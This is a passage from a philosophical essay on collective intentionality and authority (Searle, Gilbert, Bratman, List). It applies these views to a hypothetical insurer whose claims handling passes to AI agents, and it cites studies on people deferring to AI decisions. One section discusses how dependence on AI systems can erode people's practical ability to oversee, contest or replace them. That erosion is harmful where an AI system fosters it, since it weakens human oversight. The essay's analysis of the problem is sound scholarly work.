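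Unlike the neighbors, the painters share a plan. On Shapiro's own account, a group shares a plan if somebody designed it, at least in part, for them to carry out the activity, and most of them accept it. Accepting it means committing to do your own part and to let the others do theirs. Baker needn't care whether Charlie paints, but he can't hide the ladder from him. Even the plan's designer needn't intend the result. A parent might ask two children to pick up their toys, merely hoping that they will, and each child might do it to please the parent while hoping that the other won't. Shapiro would still say that they cleaned the room together.

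That explains how people who don't care about a goal can still work toward it, but not why Baker should do what Abel says. Roughly, Searle traces Abel's authority to what people recognize, Gilbert to what they have committed themselves to, and Bratman to rules they follow.

### Searle on counting as the boss

Searle's account of authority starts from money. A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but a ten-dollar bill can buy lunch only because people accept it as money. In *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, Searle calls a function like this a *status function*, meaning one that a person or thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. The rules that create status functions typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper with the right origin counts as money in the United States, and a person whom an insurer's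 directors have appointed counts as head of its claims team.

Authority can arise without an explicit rule. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle imagines people who say that they had better not decide anything until Sally gets there. If they carry on like this, they are treating Sally as the boss, although nobody appointed her. Similarly, if Clerk began to settle claims of $12,000 and nobody objected, people might eventually take it for granted that Clerk had the authority to settle them.

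A status carries *deontic powers*, which are rights, duties, permissions and authorizations that exist only because people recognize them. Searle's example is the chair of his own department. If the chair asks him to serve on a committee, and he recognizes the chair's position, he has a reason to serve even though committees are boring and nothing will happen to him if he refuses. Searle calls this a desire-independent reason. A person with such a reason can come to want to do something because he sees that he ought to. Searle thinks only humans can be moved in this way, because a creature without language couldn't think that it is under an obligation.

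This distinguishes Ana from a robber. An army occupying a foreign country can get people to obey, but Searle says it has no political authority over them unless they come to accept the status it claims. Until then they obey out of fear and prudence. He rejects the slogan that power grows out of the barrel of a gun, because a lone person with a gun is usually not very powerful. Guns give lasting power only to people who are already organized, as in an army or a police force.

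It also follows that people in authority get this kind of power from those they exercise it over. Searle thinks that even Hitler and Stalin depended on acceptance, which is why they worked so hard to maintain it by reward and terror. He also thinks that communism collapsed when large numbers of people withdrew their acceptance. An individual still usually feels powerless, as Ben would if he privately decided that Ana was no longer his boss.

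Searle's account suits the alienated painters in one respect, because Baker only has to recognize that Abel is in charge. He doesn't have to care about the house or have a we-intention with Charlie to paint it. But Searle thinks economic power is mostly the ability to offer rewards and penalties, and Baker works for the money, a reason that depends on what he wants. Searle can reply that Baker also has a reason that doesn't depend on what he wants, but doesn't act on it. That is probably right, but then the reasons that distinguish authority from bribery may do very little to explain why people turn up for work.

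### Going along

People can recognize someone's authority without approving of it. In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle says that many Germans under the Nazis accepted the institutions in the sense his theory requires, though they merely went along with them out of indifference or apathy. Leezenberg (2011), in *The Contract of Language*, objects that this blurs the line between acquiescence and consent. Searle had earlier analyzed "You're fired!" as a change in what *we*, employer and employee alike, accept. But an employee who packs up and leaves may not agree to anything, and may simply see no way to contest the decision. Leezenberg thinks Searle therefore gives rightful authority and domination the same structure, even though people are supposed to consent only to the first.

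Searle can answer that he is explaining what it is to have authority, not when someone ought to have it. A theory of what makes Ana head of the team should also cover an awful head whom nobody would have chosen. This answers the charge about legitimacy but leaves a question about acceptance open. Leezenberg lists prudence among the motives that Searle allows for accepting an institution, yet prudence also motivates the occupied population that has *not* accepted its occupiers.

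The two can be reconciled if we separate obeying an order from treating someone as entitled to give it. Ben might think Ana is a fool and keep quiet because he needs the job, but he still sends customers to her for final decisions and tells new colleagues that she approves leave. He is helping to maintain her status, for prudent reasons. Someone who hands over a bicycle to a soldier at a checkpoint obeys without helping to maintain any status. Some cases will fall in between, particularly after a long occupation, and Searle allows that these kinds of power overlap.

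### Who exactly has power over whom

Searle also defines power in general, which is broader than deontic power. Loddo reports in *The Background Power in Searle's Social Ontology* that Searle defines it as the ability to get people to do something whether or not they want to. Searle adds two requirements. Exercising power requires intentionality, so somebody has to be exercising it. We should also be able to say "who exactly has power over exactly whom" and what it gets them to do, which Loddo calls the exactness constraint. Searle was responding to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose description of power as running all through a society Searle found too vague.

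However, some power seems to be spread across a whole community. Office workers are rarely told what to wear, but most know which clothes would draw disapproval. Searle calls this *Background power*, after the Background of unspoken capacities that he thinks all thought depends on. Anyone in the community can enforce its unwritten norms on anyone else with a remark or a cold look. Searle thinks this meets his requirements for power, because the people who enforce the norms have an intention that he expresses as "we conform". He also thinks the power operates only on people who want to do something else. If a man has no wish to wear a dress, the norm against it exerts no power over him.

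Loddo raises two problems for this view. First, someone may burst out laughing at a stranger's strange behavior without meaning to punish anybody, and this unintended sanction may make the stranger stop. Second, norms affect what people want in the first place. Loddo suggests that Searle might have been happy to wear something very like a dress in the early Roman Republic. If so, the norms of his own time have affected him even though he feels no pressure from them.

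Searle can say that the laugher has influence but not power. That is a fair use of the words, and it keeps "power" for cases in which somebody is responsible. On this usage, if Clerk has no intentionality, as Searle thinks, it can't exercise power over the 300 claimants whose cases it settles each month, however much depends on what it does. Any power over them would belong to the people who put Clerk in that position. The rules Clerk drafts may also gradually change what Ben finds suspicious in a claim. Since nobody set out to change his mind, Searle would have to count that as influence too.

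His definition also leaves out the power to decide what happens to someone. An insurer that refuses a claim doesn't get the claimant to do anything, but the claimant may have to live with a leaking roof as a result. Most people would call that power, and it is probably the most important kind an insurer has.

According to a review of her book *Nonideal Social Ontology*, the philosopher Åsa Burman asks whether theories that build institutions out of collective intentionality can explain social facts that the participants don't know about. Suppose the team's rules make tenants wait twice as long as homeowners, and nobody has noticed. Having to wait longer isn't a status function, because nobody recognizes it as a status. Searle can treat the delay as an effect of powers that people do recognize, such as Ana's authority to approve the rules. This is plausible when the delay follows from one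 identifiable rule, but a long-standing disadvantage would be much harder to trace to anyone's recognized powers. Someone who wants to understand the organization may care more about that disadvantage than about the official chart.

### Gilbert on being bound by someone else's decisions

For Gilbert, authority is a larger version of Marta's right to choose the outings for José and herself. The members of a group jointly commit themselves to treat certain decisions by one person, or by a body such as a board, as binding on them. Those decisions then bind them without further agreement.

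On this account, when Ana tells Ben to take the flood claims, he is immediately obliged to do so, whether or not he likes the idea. Unlike the robber, Ana has the standing to demand that he do it and to rebuke him if he doesn't. If the rest of the team are parties to the same commitment, they can complain to him too. The commitment also limits what Ana can order, so she can't choose where Ben goes on vacation.

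On Searle's account, Ana keeps her position through continuing acceptance, while on Gilbert's she keeps it through a commitment that none of the parties can cancel alone. Because that commitment doesn't depend on the parties' private attitudes, Gilbert's account implies that Ana's authority could survive even if every member of the team had secretly stopped respecting it, provided that they had not openly agreed to end the arrangement.

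Shapiro objects that Gilbert's account requires too much commitment from people who work in organizations. In his example, Baker and Charlie paint the house without being committed to painting it "as a body". Shapiro adds that Gilbert's 2006 book on political obligation discusses authority but concentrates on when political authority rightfully imposes obligations. He says it doesn't analyze authority within institutions or explain how there can be authority over alienated people.

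The first objection is weaker than it looks, because an alienated employee can still be party to a joint commitment, just as José and Marta can when neither intends to reach the bank. Gilbert could describe the painters as having two joint commitments, one between Abel and Baker and another between Abel and Charlie. That gives Abel the standing to direct each of them. It also fits the fact that Baker doesn't complain when Charlie quits. On this description he has no standing to, because Charlie owed it to Abel, not Baker, to finish the job. The only thing Gilbert can't say is that Baker and Charlie painted the house together in her sense, and she could reasonably accept that they didn't.

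The parties are harder to identify in a company of thousands. Ben accepted his job before Ana joined the company, from a manager who has since retired. If his commitment was to that manager, it is unclear how Ana came to share in it. Gilbert can answer that Ben committed himself to accept the decisions of whoever heads the team, and that newcomers join an existing commitment when they openly accept a job. This seems right for people who know what they are joining, but less plausible for a temporary worker who clicked "I agree" on a form and has never met anybody else at the firm.

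Ordinary authority at work is also far from Gilbert's default, on which nobody can leave without the others' agreement. Ben's employment contract lets him resign with a month's notice whether or not Ana agrees. Gilbert can treat this as a special understanding that was part of the arrangement from the start, as she does with Patty and Fred's walk, but at work it is the normal case.

### A captain for the voyage

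Bratman's original account doesn't allow for orders, but Shapiro shows how to add them. In his example, some friends sail from New York to Nova Scotia, but they coordinate badly in storms and can't decide whether to stop in Maine. For their next trip, they appoint one of themselves captain. On Bratman's account, the friends still have to intend that their subplans mesh. The captain can make them mesh more quickly because she can tell the others what to do instead of bargaining with them.

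For Shapiro, the captain has authority over the crew if three things are true:

1. She intends that they adopt her orders as their own subplans and adjust their other plans to fit.
2. They intend to do so.
3. All this is common knowledge.

Someone who has accepted the captain's authority and then ignores an order is irrational in the same way as the traveler who never buys a ticket. This doesn't mean the orders deserve obedience, since a gang of bank robbers can have a captain too. Gilbert pointed out to Shapiro that the crew's intentions would also have to be fairly stable, because someone whose demands others can ignore at will isn't really an authority.

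Even so, this definition doesn't fit a company. An employee who doesn't intend to listen to the boss still has a boss, and the boss's position remains when she leaves. Shapiro's solution is the *office*, a position of power that outlasts the people who hold it. The friends could adopt a plan that makes the most experienced sailor captain on every trip, so they wouldn't have to start again whenever somebody dropped out. Once most people accept such a plan, whoever holds the office has authority under it, whatever she intends. Her acts can also count whatever she intends by them. When a bank manager stamps a loan application "Approved", the bank has approved the loan, even if she wasn't thinking about it.

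### Bratman on rules of procedure

According to Roth's (2023) review of Bratman's 2022 book, *Shared and Institutional Agency*, Bratman thinks that an institution consists of smaller groups connected by rules. The members of each group may share intentions, but he doesn't think the institution is just a large group sharing one intention.

According to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a social rule is a regular pattern of behavior that people also treat as a standard, criticizing themselves and others for departing from it. Suppose the insurer sends every claim above $10,000 to a committee of three. Because this is a rule and not just a habit, Ana will object if Ben pays a $14,000 claim himself. On Bratman's account, she objects because Ben has acted inconsistently with a policy he shares, and a policy is an intention about what to do whenever a certain kind of situation arises.

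Perhaps Baker doesn't share the policy. Bratman deals with alienated people by distinguishing the *kernel* of a rule, the people who share the policy, from its *penumbra*, the people to whom the rule applies although they don't share the policy. People in the penumbra may follow the rule to keep their jobs or because it is convenient to do what everyone else does. Baker would be in the penumbra of Abel's arrangement.

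Some of these rules are *rules of procedure*, which settle what the institution will do when its parts disagree. The sales department may want to pay claims quickly to keep customers happy, while the finance department wants to check each one. If the rule is that the board decides, the board's decision is the output of the procedure and counts as the insurer's own. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, explains that for Bratman such an output is an intention of the institution if it meets two conditions. It must either fit with the institution's other outputs or be permitted by an authorized way of resolving conflicts. It must also guide later thinking and action in the right way, so that people look for means to carry it out and avoid plans that conflict with it. No single person has to have this intention. The board might choose a compromise that none of its members wanted,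 and the insurer would still intend it.

An institution can even intend something without having any reason for it. In Bratman's example, a medical supply company intends to send supplies to a certain country. Some of its people want to relieve suffering, others want to keep promises to donors, and others think the law requires it. The company needn't take a position on which of these is its reason.

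### Three objections to Bratman's institutions

Hindriks (2023), in *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism*, reads Bratman as saying that an institution exists over and above its members, although Bratman builds it entirely out of individuals. If Hindriks is right, Bratman's individualism is milder than his work on pairs suggests, and he ends up with a modest kind of group agent, with only a few kinds of mental state and not a whole mind. Hindriks grants for the sake of argument that the institution could act for no reason, but adds that a morally accountable agent would avoid doing so.

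Brown is more critical of Bratman. We judge people partly by their reasons. Someone who visits an aged aunt hoping for an inheritance deserves less credit than someone who visits because she needs help. Brown thinks that we judge institutions the same way, and that Bratman can't explain what their reasons are. Bratman does suggest that a procedure can produce a decision with an aim included, such as "send supplies *in order to* relieve suffering". But an oil company might adopt a policy "to protect the birds in the river delta" only because green investors are watching. It might even make sure that the birds benefit, since the investors will check. Its procedure would have produced the aim of protecting birds, but its real reason would still be profit.

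Brown considers other ways Bratman might identify the institution's reasons. If they are the reasons that enough members have, any threshold for "enough" will be arbitrary. If they include every reason that any member has, the institution will have far too many. Suppose one member of a department has harassed another and neither has told anyone. Both know what happened, but it seems wrong to say that the department has evidence of harassment and is ignoring it. Brown concludes that we should attribute plans directly to institutions instead of constructing them from individuals' plans.

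That conclusion may go too far. Bratman could say that companies often have no single real reason, and that when we call the oil company cynical, we are judging the people who run it. That answer wouldn't satisfy a claimant who wants to know why the insurer refused to pay. But a decision can have authority without having a reason. Ben has to carry out the committee's refusal even if its three members voted for it on incompatible grounds.

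One of Roth's two other doubts is that something may do the job of an intention without being one. A person's intention exists among a great many beliefs and desires, and the insurer seems to have nothing like that. Bratman answers that the insurer's members have the beliefs and desires, spread among them, and that an institution's intentions are a distinct kind of intention. Roth accepts this answer up to a point, but notes that a person's beliefs and desires normally also provide a reason for the intention, and the members' may not.

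Roth's other doubt bears more directly on authority. Bratman introduced shared intention to explain the special way in which people who act together guide and criticize one another. People in the penumbra do much the same, but Bratman explains their behavior by strategy and convenience. Roth asks why strategy and convenience can't explain both cases, without shared intention. Bratman can reply that people in the penumbra have a rule to adapt to only because a kernel upholds it. Ben, for example, sends large claims to the committee to avoid trouble, and there would be no trouble if nobody cared about the rule.

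This is usually true, but a rule can survive without a kernel. Suppose everyone in an office stays until seven because each believes the others disapprove of leaving early, though none of them minds. To avoid seeming slack, they all frown at anyone who leaves at six. Everyone is in the penumbra, and the rule still works. Old organizations may have many rules like this. Roth notes that on Bratman's view, the current staff may be coping with their predecessors' institution more than taking part in it.

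### Roles without participation

None of these accounts requires everyone who fills a role in an organization to share its intentions. Dilbert has a job and a desk at Microsoft and permission to change its code, but he doesn't share its intention to release an operating system. So filling a role doesn't show that Clerk shares the organization's intentions either.

But according to one proposal, an AI system becomes a member of an organization by filling the right sort of role, even if it has no intentions, knowledge or consciousness. If every machine that helps a group function were a member, the insurer's printers would be members. If no machine without consciousness could be a member, an organization run almost entirely by AI systems would have hardly any members, even though it still made decisions. The proposal avoids both results by basing membership on roles. Some positions carry deontic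 powers to create or change institutional facts in a way that counts as the group's own decision or commitment. A human who holds such a position is a member, so an AI system that does the equivalent job in the same position should be a member too.

Clerk seems to qualify. If it approves a claim for $4,000, the insurer owes the claimant $4,000, just as if Ben had approved it. Searle would classify Ben's approval as a *declaration*, an utterance that makes something the case by representing it as the case, as when a chairperson says "the meeting is adjourned". A particular approval apparently doesn't need a particular intention behind it, since the bank manager's stamp takes effect whatever the manager has in mind. This weakens the objection that only a being with intentions can declare anything.

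That is a good reply about approvals, but it doesn't show that Clerk has the power to approve. A court might select jurors by drawing numbers from a drum, and anyone whose number comes up has a legal duty to attend. The drum's output changes an institutional fact, but the authority belongs to the court, which has decided to exercise it by using a drum. Similarly, the insurer's directors may have given Clerk the power to settle small claims, or they may have decided that whatever Clerk produces counts as their own settlement. Either way, the payments would be the same.

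Searle's examples favor the second description. A ten-dollar bill has a status, but the right to buy things with it belongs to the person holding it. Clerk could likewise have a status while the rights that came with it belonged to people. Gilbert's account also allows for this. Team members could jointly commit to following whatever rules Clerk drafts, just as they could agree to abide by a coin toss. Ben would then owe it to Ana and his colleagues to follow the rules, even if Clerk couldn't demand anything of him.

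Roles like Ben's also carry duties. Searle notes that the president of the United States can veto laws and must also report to Congress every year. Ben may approve claims, but he has to declare an interest if the claimant is his cousin, explain his decisions to an auditor and accept a reprimand if he has been careless. As the insurer has set things up, Clerk has the power to approve, while Ana has to answer to the auditor. A defender of the proposal could say that Clerk could easily be given a duty to explain its decisions. Clerk could produce explanations, but whether it can be under a duty, or only under instructions, is the same problem that came up with joint commitment, and giving Clerk a job title doesn't solve it.

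The proposal also has trouble keeping out simple machines. When a cash machine hands over $100, the customer's balance falls by $100 and the withdrawal counts as the bank's payment. Bank tellers held a position with exactly this power, and they were members of the bank. By the same reasoning, the cash machine should be a member too, and so should many other machines that the proposal was supposed to exclude.

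The natural way to repair the proposal is to require discretion. A cash machine checks a code and a balance, whereas Clerk reads a surveyor's report, weighs it against the photographs and decides whether the damage was accidental. This difference does seem to matter. But we would have to define discretion in terms of weighing considerations, settling on one outcome and sticking to it, and those are the marks of an intention in Bratman's sense. The proposal was attractive because it made membership independent of what goes on inside Clerk, but if membership requires discretion, we would need evidence about that after all.

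Organizations also need members less urgently than the dilemma suggests. Searle points out that a corporation is an abstract entity that people can declare into existence because a law lets them, and that it is not made up of the people who work there. Shapiro mentions that the papacy continues to exist between popes. An organization with very few human members would be strange but not contradictory, as long as enough outsiders, such as customers, courts and banks, kept recognizing it.

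Clerk could be a member in a stronger sense if it belonged to the kernel of one of the insurer's rules. That would depend on how it treated the rule, and a title would be neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose Clerk notices that Ben has paid the $14,000 claim without the committee. It could ignore the payment because checking Ben's work isn't among its tasks. Or it could point out the breach to him, refuse to bypass the committee itself when he suggests it, and propose a clearer rule if breaches became common. Du and colleagues' coding agents did something like proposing a clearer rule. As far as anyone could tell from its behavior, an agent that did all three would be treating the rule as a standard for everyone, which Dilbert doesn't do.

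## Where power lies when AI systems fill some of the roles

Suppose the insurer's lawyers read Searle and conclude that Clerk can't take part in any collective intention. They might find this reassuring, because it seems to follow that people hold all of the insurer's power, however many jobs Clerk does. The reasoning would go like this:

1. An organization's power consists in its participants' collective intentions, their recognition of statuses, or their joint commitments.
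2. AI systems are not participants.
3. So the power of a mixed organization lies with its human participants.

Searle, Bratman and Gilbert don't make this argument, but each provides a version of its opening claim, that AI systems are not participants. Searle's account supports this claim most strongly and Bratman's supports it least. Even if the claim is true, the conclusion might be false.

### Clerk under the three accounts

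On Searle's account, Clerk can settle claims up to $10,000 only because people accept that its decisions count as the insurer's. The directors treat them that way, Ben acts on them, the bank pays out, and claimants deposit the money. In effect, these people lend Clerk its powers, and if enough of them stopped accepting its decisions, its payment orders would be worthless. On Searle's definition, Clerk can't exercise power, so someone else must hold the powers it is lent. The lawyers would say that the people who lend those powers hold them.

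But claimants are among the lenders, and they have hardly any power over Clerk's decisions. An ordinary boss's authority works in a similar way. Ben's recognition helps to give Ana her authority, but he doesn't hold it. The people whose recognition creates a power are therefore not always the people who hold it. Clerk's powers are held by whoever can direct them or take them away. At the insurer, that is mainly the directors, who set the $10,000 limit, and Ana, who has the switch.

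On Bratman's account, much depends on whether Clerk shares in the planning. When Ben says he can manage only one disputed claim and Clerk changes the schedule, the resulting schedule is partly Clerk's doing. If exchanges like this are typical, Clerk has some say in what the team does, though it may not be much, since people who share an intention can have very unequal influence over how they carry it out. A junior colleague whom everyone consults and then overrules shares the plan but has little power.

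If Clerk doesn't share in the planning, it is a constraint on the plans of people who do. Ana and Ben work around its rules as sailors work around the tide. The tide affects where a boat ends up, but nobody thinks it has power over the crew. But someone could change Clerk's rules, so if those rules shape the team's work, we can ask who left them as they are.

On Gilbert's account, a team that jointly committed itself to following Clerk's rules would be bound by them, even though Clerk would owe the team nothing. If Ana ordered Ben to pay a friend's claim, he could rebuke her, because she is a party to the commitment that gives her authority and she would have overstepped that authority. If Clerk drafted an absurd rule, Ben could complain only to his colleagues, and none of them could release him from it alone. The team could drop the rules together, but only if someone was willing to suggest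 it.

### Replacing Ben, then Ana

Suppose Ben retires and the insurer gives his hundred claims to a second AI agent. Ana may still think of the work as something "we" are doing. For Searle, she is like the person who hallucinates a helper, because she has a we-intention that nobody shares. The directors still recognize her as head of the claims team, though she is no longer anyone's boss.

On Bratman's account, the two agents might share an intention with each other, as the agents that restored a missing file in July 2026 came close to doing. Ana might also share one with them, if they count as junior participants. If the agents merely work side by side, there is only Ana's own plan and any plans she shares with people outside the team. On Gilbert's account, Ben's retirement ended his commitment with Ana, on terms they both understood from the start. She still has obligations to the directors,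 but within the team she can change the arrangements as freely as José can go back to drinking coffee.

Ana's power grows in one way even as the collective intention shrinks. Ben could have refused to apply a rule he thought illegal, warned a claimant or reported Ana to the auditor, and she had to take that into account. If the agents do whatever she tells them, she no longer needs anyone's cooperation within the team. So her power over claimants can't consist in an intention she shares with her team. Searle's version of the argument still holds, because she depends on recognition from the directors, the bank and the courts.

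Finally, the insurer replaces Ana with a third agent, which supervises the other two and can switch them off. The team still settles 400 claims a month. For Searle, nobody in the team intends anything, and on Gilbert's account probably nobody in it is committed to anything. For Bratman, the three agents may share an intention, or they may only be programs whose outputs fit together. All three philosophers could still point to people outside the team, above all the directors, whose policy is to treat the team's output as the insurer's decisions. The argument therefore implies that the directors now hold the power over claimants, although they may never have read a claim.

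That seems right for now, since the directors could close the team tomorrow. It may not stay right if they can no longer tell when the team is going wrong, or can no longer manage without it.

### Recognition that nobody withdraws

Searle thinks authority depends on acceptance because people can withdraw their acceptance. But people who supervise AI systems often let a decision stand even when they can see it is mistaken.

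Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a score of 5 out of 10 that was clearly wrong. The fair score was 8 in the version with four correct answers and 2 in the version with only one. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the score and told others that an AI system had. They then asked each teacher what score the exercise deserved.

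When the original score was too harsh, the teachers' own scores were on average about 1.4 points from the fair score if they thought a colleague had given the original, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI system had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair score by 0.3 points, or 22 percent. The label made no significant difference when the original score was too generous.

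On average, the teachers who saw the harsh score corrected only about half of its three-point error, whoever they thought had given the score. The score already on the page seems to have influenced them more than the label did. If the same is true of Ana, it matters that Clerk always decides first. The study is probably less informative about harder cases, because the list made the fair score easy to work out.

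People choosing job candidates deferred more to AI. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people worked with simulated language models. According to HR Dive, people who had no AI help, or help from a neutral system, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. Those working with a severely biased system made choices only slightly less biased than its recommendations. TechRepublic reported the result under the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

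Programmers are much less passive. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyzes real coding sessions and finds that users interrupted the AI agent or pushed back in 50.2 percent of their prompts. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, and often has to live with the result. Ana never sees the claimant's roof, so she would have to look for Clerk's mistakes.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment in which people evaluated loans alongside an algorithm. Overriding the algorithm helped mainly when they noticed that it was contradicting itself, and too much disagreement made the decisions worse.

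Organizations also decide who may overrule an AI system. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines, where an AI system decides how much to restock. One group of workers couldn't change the system's decisions, another could change them freely, and a third could only reduce the quantities, for at most two products per machine. Workers who could make any change cut inventory by 1.95 percent but also cut sales by 1.19 percent. Those limited to two products cut inventory by 1.28 percent without hurting sales, because they chose more carefully what to change.

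A company with results like these has a good commercial reason to limit its workers' right to overrule the AI. The supervising workers then have only as much power over the system as the company gives them, and the company can reduce that power whenever its results favor doing so.

Even someone who notices a mistake and has the right to overrule it may have no alternative to the system. If Ana turns Clerk off while Ben is still there, he can settle 100 of the month's 400 claims, and the other 300 pile up. If she turns it off after he has gone, nobody settles any. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about whole societies, saying that delegating a great deal to AI may reduce people's influence if they grow dependent on the systems and lose the practical means of contesting or replacing them. By this standard, how much power Ana has lost depends on whether she could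 hire three more people like Ben and how long that would take, as well as on Clerk's share of the claims.

Searle can accept all of this, since he never claimed that withdrawing recognition was easy. Nobody can stop accepting money, for example, and carry on a normal life. But if the people who maintain a power can't in practice withdraw their support, it is odd to say that they hold the power. Their recognition explains why Clerk's payments count as the insurer's, but it doesn't show that anyone controls those payments.

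### Power that nobody meant to have

If power is an ability, people can have it without intending anything. Suppose a woman inherits most of the insurer's shares and hasn't yet opened the lawyer's letter. She has the power to replace the board but no intentions about the insurer, because she doesn't know she owns it. Her power rests on recognition, because the law treats the owner of the shares as entitled to vote them, but it doesn't consist in any plan of hers or any agreement with others.

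Some power doesn't rest on recognition of that kind either. Suppose the company supplying the model behind Clerk could halt claims handling by withdrawing it. Nobody at the insurer has recognized the supplier as having any authority over claims, and the contract may not mention claims. The supplier can still get the insurer to accept a higher price, because the insurer depends on the model. Searle could rightly say that this power depends on recognized statuses further back, such as the supplier's ownership of the model, but those statuses don't explain why the supplier has so much power over this insurer when it may have very little over a competitor that kept its human staff.

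So the argument's opening claim is too strong if "consists in" means that an organization's power is nothing more than its participants' intentions, recognition or commitments. More plausibly, these create many of the positions from which people exercise power, and dependence then makes some positions much more powerful than anyone intended.

### Three judges

A more fundamental objection is that the organization itself might hold the power. The best-known defense of the idea that groups can be agents is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Their work draws on a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had discussed, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is legally liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

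| | Valid contract? | Broke it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's opinions are inconsistent even though each judge's opinions are consistent. If the court votes on the verdict, it will find the defendant not liable, although most of its members think there was a contract and most think he broke it. If it votes on the two questions instead and derives the verdict from the answers, it will find him liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't.

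The group's conclusion can even be one that no member accepts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, three colleagues will take the train from an airport only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails just one of these tests, and each has a different test in mind. The train therefore passes every test by two votes to one, and the group concludes that it should take the train, although each member alone would decide against it.

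Pettit argues that a group that follows this second procedure has views of its own. It draws conclusions from its earlier judgments, as a rational person does, and we can't infer those conclusions from what its members think. If the court orders the defendant to pay, it is natural to say that the *court* did it, since most of the judges think he owes nothing. On this view, the court holds the power over him.

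The encyclopedia entry gives an individualist reply. Each judge may be following the procedure because they want the court's decisions to be consistent. Their intentions, including the intention to go along with a result they disagree with, would then explain the verdict after all. Bratman could describe this as a shared policy about how the court reaches its decisions.

The judges also keep more power than the example suggests. If Judge B knew how the others would vote, he could save the defendant by voting that there was no valid contract. Judge C could do the same by voting that the defendant hadn't broken it. They don't do this because they vote honestly on each question. The court can reach a verdict that most of the judges reject only as long as they let it, so the example doesn't show that the court has any power independent of them.

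It does show that power over the result can lie with whoever chose the procedure. Someone who knew how the judges were likely to split could decide the case by choosing what they voted on. That person might be a clerk with no vote.

Ana, Ben and Clerk can face the same problem as the judges when they decide whether to pay $14,000 for a damaged kitchen. They will pay only if the damage was accidental and the policy was in force. Ana thinks both are true. Ben thinks the damage was accidental but that the policy had lapsed. Clerk thinks the policy was in force but that the damage was deliberate. If they vote on each question separately, the insurer pays, although Ben and Clerk would both have refused the claim.

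Ana and Ben disagree about whether the policy was in force, so Clerk's vote settles the question. The two people's votes alone therefore don't determine what the insurer does. If an organization's power lies with its human participants, we should be able to explain its decisions by what those participants decided, and here we can't fully do so. It doesn't follow that Clerk has power, since a coin toss could also have broken the tie.

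### Groups as agents and machines as agents

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defends group agents on different grounds. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing goals, and many scholars of international relations do the same with states. List thinks we can't make sense of these organizations' behavior otherwise. He also thinks we have provisional reason to accept as real whatever our best explanations can't do without, which is how we come to believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields. He doesn't extend the argument to every group that acts together. When workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers, even if they share an intention.

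A skeptic might doubt that the explanations are indispensable, because an economist outside a firm may need to treat it as a single agent, while someone who had sat in on every meeting might not. List's view is more convincing for an insurer with thousands of employees, whose decisions result from procedures that no one person could follow from beginning to end.

List then draws a parallel between group agents and AI systems. For him, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Humans meet these conditions, and he thinks that some animals, organizations and AI systems do too. He suggests that group agency can be seen as a special case of artificial intelligence. If that is right, it is hard to accept that an insurer can have power but deny that Clerk could merely because Clerk isn't human,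 since the insurer isn't human either.

One possible difference is that people supply the understanding behind an insurer's decisions, and nobody does this for Clerk. But this difference shrinks as the insurer replaces its staff. After Ben and Ana have gone, the insurer still has goals, information about its claims and the ability to pay them, so it still meets List's conditions. In his terms, the insurer held the power over claimants all along, and replacing its staff changed only how it made its decisions.

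That description has the advantage of continuity, and claimants can learn from it whom to sue. But it leaves out whether any person could have decided differently, which they might want to know. "The insurer refused your claim" is equally true whether Ana agonized over the decision or three agents processed it overnight.

Extensive automation could also undermine the claim that the insurer is itself an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that if someone else's attitudes and behavior fully explain what a group does, we have no reason to credit the group with a mind. If copies of one model made nearly all of the insurer's decisions, the insurer's conduct might be easier to explain by the model's behavior than by any goals of the insurer, and the model would then be a better candidate for the agent than the company.

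*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) proposes that people and AI systems can together form a new collective agent, but only if they share goals, contribute different abilities, and interact in a stable and reliable way. A doctor who understands a patient's circumstances might form such an agent with a system that finds patterns in thousands of scans. The paper criticizes traditional theories for focusing on whether each member has the right kind of mind rather than on what the whole system can do. It also wrongly claims that Bratman and Gilbert base collective intentionality on shared consciousness, which neither of them requires.

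The obvious objection to this proposal is that it would count every driver with a navigation app as a collective agent. In response, the article distinguishes contributions that help make up the agent's thinking from those that only assist it. This is the same distinction between participants and tools that was hard to draw for Clerk, so the proposal needs an independent way to draw it.

The article's condition about goals is also too demanding. Besides agreement on an objective, it requires that the AI system consistently act in accordance with ethical norms and people's long-term interests. By that standard, an insurer that used Clerk to cheat widows would not be a collective agent, however well Ana and Clerk worked together. But Gilbert's bank robbers do act together, and a theory of power has to cover organizations that behave badly.

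Even if Ana and Clerk form a hybrid agent, we learn only that together they have power over claimants, not how they divide it. A partnership in which Ana reads nothing and approves everything could be very stable, and she and Clerk would certainly contribute different things to it.

### The left-handed employees

The philosopher David Storrs-Fox gives a reason to doubt the last step of the argument, from the claim that AI systems aren't participants to the conclusion that the people hold the power. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* is about blame. Storrs-Fox argues that when a mixed group does something wrong, its human members don't always form a group of their own that could be held responsible. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, probably don't form a group agent that excludes the right-handed ones, because they have no goals and perform no actions as left-handed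 employees. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents wouldn't by itself turn the left-handed ones into a group agent.

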